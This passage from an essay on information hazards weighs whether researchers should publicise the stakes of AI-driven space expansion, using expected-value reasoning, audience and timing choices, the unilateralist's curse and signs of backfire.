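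Davies and colleagues offer the model as one possible explanation of why governments support space companies. They note that SpaceX has received more than $15 billion in American government contracts since 2015. But governments also want launches, satellites and jobs, and the paper presents no case of a government that subsidised a space company to improve its position in treaty talks. It does give a historical parallel for the eventual agreement. European governments long licensed private ships to seize foreign cargo, then agreed to ban the practice in 1856, after the conflicts had become so intense that governments gained more by cooperating. Waiting for a conflict to become that intense would be a poor plan for space if the leader could get too far ahead to catch in the meantime.

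### Who controls the negotiations

Publicity may achieve little because the countries and companies that lead these talks already know what they want. 80,000 Hours expects that changing their course will usually be hard, although academics and think-tank researchers sometimes manage it. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) compares space companies to the chartered trading companies of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries, which served governments but had considerable autonomy. It warns that companies could gain dominant control of space infrastructure and take over work that governments would normally do, such as setting standards. The American delegate in Vienna wanted private companies to contribute more, and warned that the committee might otherwise be left behind.

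Wiblin doubted that weaker countries would get anything even from a successful negotiation. He expected the United States and China to divide the resources between them, and asked why they would share with a country like Indonesia. Indonesia's power to block a text in Vienna under the consensus rule doesn't extend to blocking launches. MacAskill answered that even a division between the two powers would be better than one country or company taking everything, since it would spread power more widely and reduce the risk of war. That is a much smaller gain than the benefit for all countries that the Outer Space Treaty promises.

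Questions about the very distant future might be easier to settle. 80,000 Hours reasons that governments care little about benefits that might arrive long after they are gone, so they can be generous about them and use their votes to show goodwill, though it says this isn't obviously what happens in practice. MacAskill seems to rely on similar indifference when he hopes to add a clause on other stars without much pushback.

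Publicity about AI would make officials less indifferent to limits on space expansion. An official who believes expansion is centuries away may accept a limit without much thought, but one who expects it within ten years has a reason to seek exceptions. Keeping officials uninformed would only postpone the problem, because a clause that passed unnoticed would have few defenders when someone wanted to break it.

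## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

An author with something to say about cosmic stakes can weigh the good it might do against the harm with a simple rule. Publish if

added chance of a restraint agreement × value of the agreement > added chance of a race × harm of the race

"Added" means compared with what would happen if the author said nothing. If SpaceX would soon have persuaded a ministry anyway, the author adds little by persuading it first.

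### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an agreement would do as much good as a race would do harm. Suppose also that if nobody yet knew about the stakes, publicity would raise the chance of a race by 5 percentage points and the chance of an agreement by 2. Silence would then be better, because the net expected harm of publicity would equal that of a 3-point rise in the chance of a race.

But some people already know. Suppose 90% of the actors capable of racing have noticed the prize, but only 20% of the people who might support restraint have. Publicity can inform only the remaining 10% of capable actors, so it adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points to the chance of a race. It can still inform 80% of the potential supporters, so it adds 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 points to the chance of an agreement. With these numbers, publishing is better by 1.1 points.

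Changing any one of these inputs far enough reverses the answer:

| Input | Value in the example | Silence is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors who already know | 90% | below 68% |
| Potential supporters of restraint who already know | 20% | above 75% |
| Harm of a race, relative to the value of an agreement | 1 | above 3.2 |
| Added chance of a race if nobody knew | 5 points | above 16 points |
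| Added chance of an agreement if nobody knew | 2 points | below 0.63 points |

The share of capable actors who already know depends on the claim being publicized. For the claim that space is rich in resources, 90% may be too low. For the claim that AI could bring self-replicating industry within years, the share could be closer to 30%, in which case publicity would add 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a race. An author could therefore be right to publish on how valuable space is but wrong to publish on how soon someone could claim it.

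The assumption of equal stakes favors publishing. If an agreement is valuable only because it prevents a race, its value equals the full harm of a race only if the race would otherwise be certain and the agreement would be sure to stop it. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a race without an agreement, and a 60% chance that an agreement would prevent it. The agreement is then worth 30% of the harm of a race, and the benefit of publishing falls from 1.6 points to 0.48, just under the 0.5 points against publishing.

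The example also assumes that publicity has no effect on actors who already know about the prize, but a government that knows may still change course when it learns that its rival has read the same report. If that effect added more than 1.1 percentage points to the chance of a race, silence would be better even if 90% of capable actors already knew.

Nobody can measure these inputs well, so the rule won't settle many arguments. It is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about publishing may agree on how bad a race would be and differ only on how much defence ministries have already worked out, which they could partly check.

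### Choosing an audience

The rule tests one plan at a time, but an author usually has several, and a plan that passes may still be worse than another. A paper that only space lawyers read might add 0.1 points to the chance of a race and 1.4 to the chance of an agreement, for a margin of 1.3 points. General publicity has a margin of 1.1 points and five times the added risk of a race.

| Option | What speaks for it | How it fails |
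|---|---|---|
| Silence | The author can end it at any time | Other people publish, or one actor notices first and meets no opposition |
| Private briefings | They reach the people who decide, and can answer their questions | They leak, or inform only the strongest actor |
| Papers for space lawyers | They reach the people who draft rules | Nobody acts on them, or someone uses them to find loopholes |
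| General essays | Critics can find mistakes, and future officials may read them | Readers forget the conditions, and some start companies |
| Mass campaigns | They create voters who would object to a breach | They turn into slogans about beating a rival, and nobody can call them off |

The rule doesn't account for the fact that publishing is irreversible, while an author who stays quiet can still publish later. But one person's silence achieves little while others are talking. The public outline of Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* lists, among the topics discussed, whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" behind it, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites. Researchers can also lose credibility by staying silent, because a government that found out they had foreseen a grab and said nothing might reasonably wonder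 whether they had told someone else in private.

Even private briefings can start a race. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he at first vowed to tell no one, but that he confided in colleagues when war broke out because he feared Germany was working on a bomb, and that this triggered Britain's bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Historians usually give more of the credit to a 1940 memorandum by two other physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, which was also a secret briefing.

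The American government is the easiest for most of these authors to brief, and it is also the best placed to make a pre-emptive claim to space. Briefing Washington alone raises the chance of a grab without putting anyone else in a position to resist it. If the briefing then leaks, Beijing learns both the argument and that Washington heard it in secret, which is worse than both governments reading it in a journal. An author can reduce these risks by giving the same text to several governments, including some that could never win a race, and by leaving out anything that would cause trouble if a rival read it.

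Space lawyers are the smallest audience that can do something useful with the argument. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, show how a paper for them can discuss explosive growth without seeming to urge countries to compete. They propose that people should use no more than an eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while growth in space remains exponential. Once an eighth is in use, three more doublings would use up everything. If the space economy grew by 3.5% a year, it would reach the limit in about 400 years and then have 60 years left to stop growing. The paper presents running out of material as a threat to everyone and doesn't identify any country as the likely winner. The weakness of such a paper is that officials can ignore it, and they have little reason to act on a limit that is 400 years away.

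General essays attract better criticism. Stone learned from a forum reader that the range he had published needed support, which he would not have learned by circulating a private memo. General essays also reach people their authors did not intend to reach. For example, a book about losing control of AI was read by people who then founded an AI company.

A mass campaign makes most sense once there is a rule to defend. Before then, it has to motivate people with either the prize or the danger of someone else winning it. Evidence on race language comes mostly from surveys of the American public, so it can't show how a foreign ministry would react to such a campaign. A campaign is also the hardest option to correct, because an author can revise a paper but can't control a slogan that politicians have adopted.

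### What to include

Engineering detail is the easiest to leave out, because people who write rules rarely need it. A lawyer has to know that an industry might double in months, but not how. Bostrom adds that just showing something is possible can help others replicate it, so an author should be wary of publishing a working simulation even without the design behind it.

Sometimes, though, an argument can't be made without the detail. Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016), in *The Peaks of Eternal Light*, explained how a country might take over some of the most valuable ground on the Moon without claiming to own it. A few ridges near the lunar poles get sunlight almost all the time, and together they cover about one square kilometre. The Outer Space Treaty requires visitors to another country's equipment to avoid interfering with its normal operations. So a country could lay a bare wire at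 least 100 metres long along a ridge, use it as a radio telescope to watch the Sun, and point out that any visitor would ruin the data. Elvis and colleagues thought this feasible within years, and warned that identifying such scarce resources could trigger a "scramble for the Moon".

They had published instructions for the thing they were warning about. That was probably still the right choice, because without a realistic experiment, lawyers could have dismissed the loophole as a quibble. The instructions also didn't make it easier to land at the pole, which is the hard part. No country appears to have tried it in the ten years since, although few have been able to. Describing a gap in the law in detail helps drafters close it, but a detailed explanation of how to build a self-copying factory would remove the main obstacle to a space grab and give drafters almost nothing they could use.

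Any message should state the uncertainty about a first mover's lead in its main sentence, because readers will repeat that sentence and forget the rest. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay on LessWrong, says of a different argument that arguments get shorter as they travel and "the qualifier is the first thing to go". Readers could easily repeat Shulman's figure of a 4,096-fold lead without its assumption of monthly doubling. "A one-year lead could be decisive if industry doubles monthly, and minor if it doubles every five years" is clumsy, but it is hard to shorten into a reason to panic. An author can test a draft by asking a few people to summarise it a week after reading it. If they all say that the first country into space wins, the draft needs rewriting, even if its footnotes explain the uncertainty carefully.

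Calling a race a shared loss works only if the author names the loss, such as a war or an accident with unsafe AI. The waste of resources in a free-for-all, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* describes, is a weaker example because most of it would happen around other stars. A badly chosen comparison can give the opposite impression. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and that the land still makes it powerful. This shows how a temporary lead can last, but a reader who works for a country with such a lead could see it as a success story.

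The same paper lists ways in which a leading country or company might make its advantage permanent, including buying up power sites before others see their value, filing huge numbers of patents, and building solar farms in space where the law is unclear. The list could help a regulator decide what to watch, but also give a strategist a plan. MacAskill and Moorhouse do at least offer a remedy, which is to agree on rules early enough that cooperating looks better than going rogue.

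A specific proposal gives frightened readers an alternative to racing, but the details matter. The one-eighth limit, for example, includes no rule for dividing the eighth. If whoever arrived first could take it, the limit would leave less to claim and so give everyone more reason to hurry. The limit also covers planets, moons, comets and asteroids but not sunlight. Mercury has only about a twentieth of the mass of the solar system's rocky planets and moons, excluding Earth, so the 2013 plan to dismantle it for a Dyson swarm would fit well within the limit if Venus counts as exploitable. And if industry doubled every eight months, the last three doublings would take two years instead of 60. Elvis and Milligan were not writing about transformative AI, and anyone adapting their proposal to it would have to add shares for each country, a limit on the use of sunlight and a much earlier trigger.

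Attaching a proposal doesn't make a message safe either. MacAskill warns in *How to make the future better* that many efforts to stop one country from dominating after AGI could further an arms race, depending on how people carry them out. A proposal that plainly favors the author's own country is likely to do this.

### Choosing a time

If an author convinces a government of the stakes while nobody can build self-replicating industry in space, the government can make speeches and fund research, but it can't take the asteroid belt. Restrictions are also far easier to adopt in principle before anyone has an interest in breaking them, as Elvis and Milligan argue.

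Early publicity can still do harm. OpenAI's founders couldn't build AGI in 2015, but they could start a company to pursue it. A government persuaded today that space is worth claiming could pay for the robots, rockets and chips it would need later, and it would then have a lead by the time anyone could make a claim. If an author says that the race will begin in 2032 and it doesn't, officials may also ignore the next warning. It is safer to tie a warning to an event, such as a machine on the Moon making most of its own parts, than to a year.

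Once someone has begun to build, the builder has little to learn from publicity. Publicity might still alert everyone else in time to object, so the case for it gets stronger. But the builder now has something to lose from a rule, and its industry keeps growing while the others negotiate.

A new announcement may do the most harm when one or two actors have become able to start claiming space but haven't realised it. Publicity at that point could prompt them to start before any rule exists. An author may not recognise that this period has begun, since nobody will announce it. That is a reason to publish proposals for restraint early, and to be more careful about technical estimates as the technology improves.

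Diplomatic calendars also matter. The working group on space resources in Vienna plans to finish in 2027, so even a modest legal paper that delegates can read before then might change a few words of the text. A paper published in 2028, however good, would have to wait for another process. Authors can also prepare an explanation for the first visible demonstration of self-copying machinery in space, which will attract more attention than anything they write. Reporters and ministers will want an explanation that week, and it would be better if the one they found also set out limits.

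### The unilateralist's curse

Several groups may be considering whether to publish the same information, and it becomes public if any one of them does. Suppose publishing would do more harm than good, and each of five groups independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%.

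Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg, one of the three, had also co-written the 2013 paper on dismantling Mercury. The general formula is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance that one group misjudges a harmful act as good, and N is the number of groups able to act. Nobody has to be selfish, careless or biased. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of many honest estimates is usually too high. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts from the parallel with auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

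The main remedy is to consult the others before acting. If the five groups voted and all accepted the result, a harmful publication would need at least three mistaken votes, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Giving every group a veto would prevent more harmful publications, but it would also block more good ones. If each group had a 20% chance of wrongly thinking a good publication dangerous, at least one would block it 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to vetoes in the UN Security Council. A colleague who demands silence because of a private hunch is acting just as unilaterally as one who publishes because of one.

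Consulting others takes time and exposes the information to more people who might leak it. For an idea hazard, asking whether to publish may do most of the harm that publishing would. The result also depends on who is consulted. A poll of researchers who write about space and AI would probably lean towards publishing, because it would miss anyone who kept quiet out of caution. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since many of them know each other and have read the same essays. This correlation makes the 67% too high, but it also makes their agreement less reassuring. An author would learn more from a space lawyer, an arms-control negotiator or someone from a country without its own rockets.

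When consultation is too risky, an author can still allow for the curse by guessing how a majority of the people able to publish would vote and following that guess. An author can also require a stronger case for publishing when more people could publish. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors have the same spread, a group should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two groups, and at least one standard deviation above zero when there are four. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* similarly argues that agents who take their own fallibility into account largely escape the curse, and that it is not a flaw of collective action as such.

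Critics think the idea of the unilateralist's curse is itself harmful. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history offers many admirable unilateralists, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that other pressures to conform may once have made unilateral action too rare.

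Several groups have already published the general claim that space is rich and the first to arrive might gain a lasting advantage, so consulting colleagues before repeating it would be mostly a formality. The unilateralist's curse still applies to information that only a few people have, such as Stone's model of building times or a tested estimate of how fast machines could copy themselves. A short pause before publishing that kind of information could be worthwhile. American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and met at Asilomar in California the following February to set guidelines. The pause lasted less than a year. But they were a small profession whose members could find one another, and space researchers would have more trouble getting SpaceX to join a similar meeting.

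### Recognising a backfire

Officials were arguing for moving early before most of this research appeared, so an official saying that the first country on the Moon will get the best sites doesn't prove that the research influenced them. An author needs a record of how governments and companies talked before publication, and should then watch for details that probably came from the publication, such as a distinctive number, a phrase or a footnote.

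| Sign | Innocent explanation | What the author can do |
|---|---|---|
| An official cites the argument to justify an early claim | The official wanted the claim anyway and needed a reason | Reply publicly and quickly, with the conditions the official left out |
| A budget request relies on a doubling time or a permanent lead | The ministry has its own analysts | Offer the legislators who review it the range of estimates, including slow ones |
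| A rival's state media quotes the work as proof of hostile plans | The rival would have found another quotation | Brief the rival's researchers directly, and show that the proposal binds both sides |
| A company uses the argument to ask for priority or a waiver | Companies always ask | Send the regulator a comment on what the waiver would allow at a large scale |
| Governments hurry to occupy sites before a rule takes effect | They had planned the missions for years | Propose a cut-off date before the rush began, so that hurrying earns nothing |

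Any one of these signs is weak evidence, because each has an innocent explanation. Several from people who cite the same work should change the author's plans. The author should then hold back any technical follow-up and stop giving the talk that officials keep misquoting, but keep promoting the limits. Withdrawing from the subject would leave it to people who use the argument to support claims to space. Deleting the original would be worse, because copies would survive and the deletion would draw attention to them.

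It helps to decide in advance what would count as a backfire and to ask someone outside the project to judge, because an author whom a defence minister has just quoted will be tempted to see influence as success. The most serious response might also leave no public trace. A government that was persuaded by the argument and began a classified programme would have good reason not to cite it.
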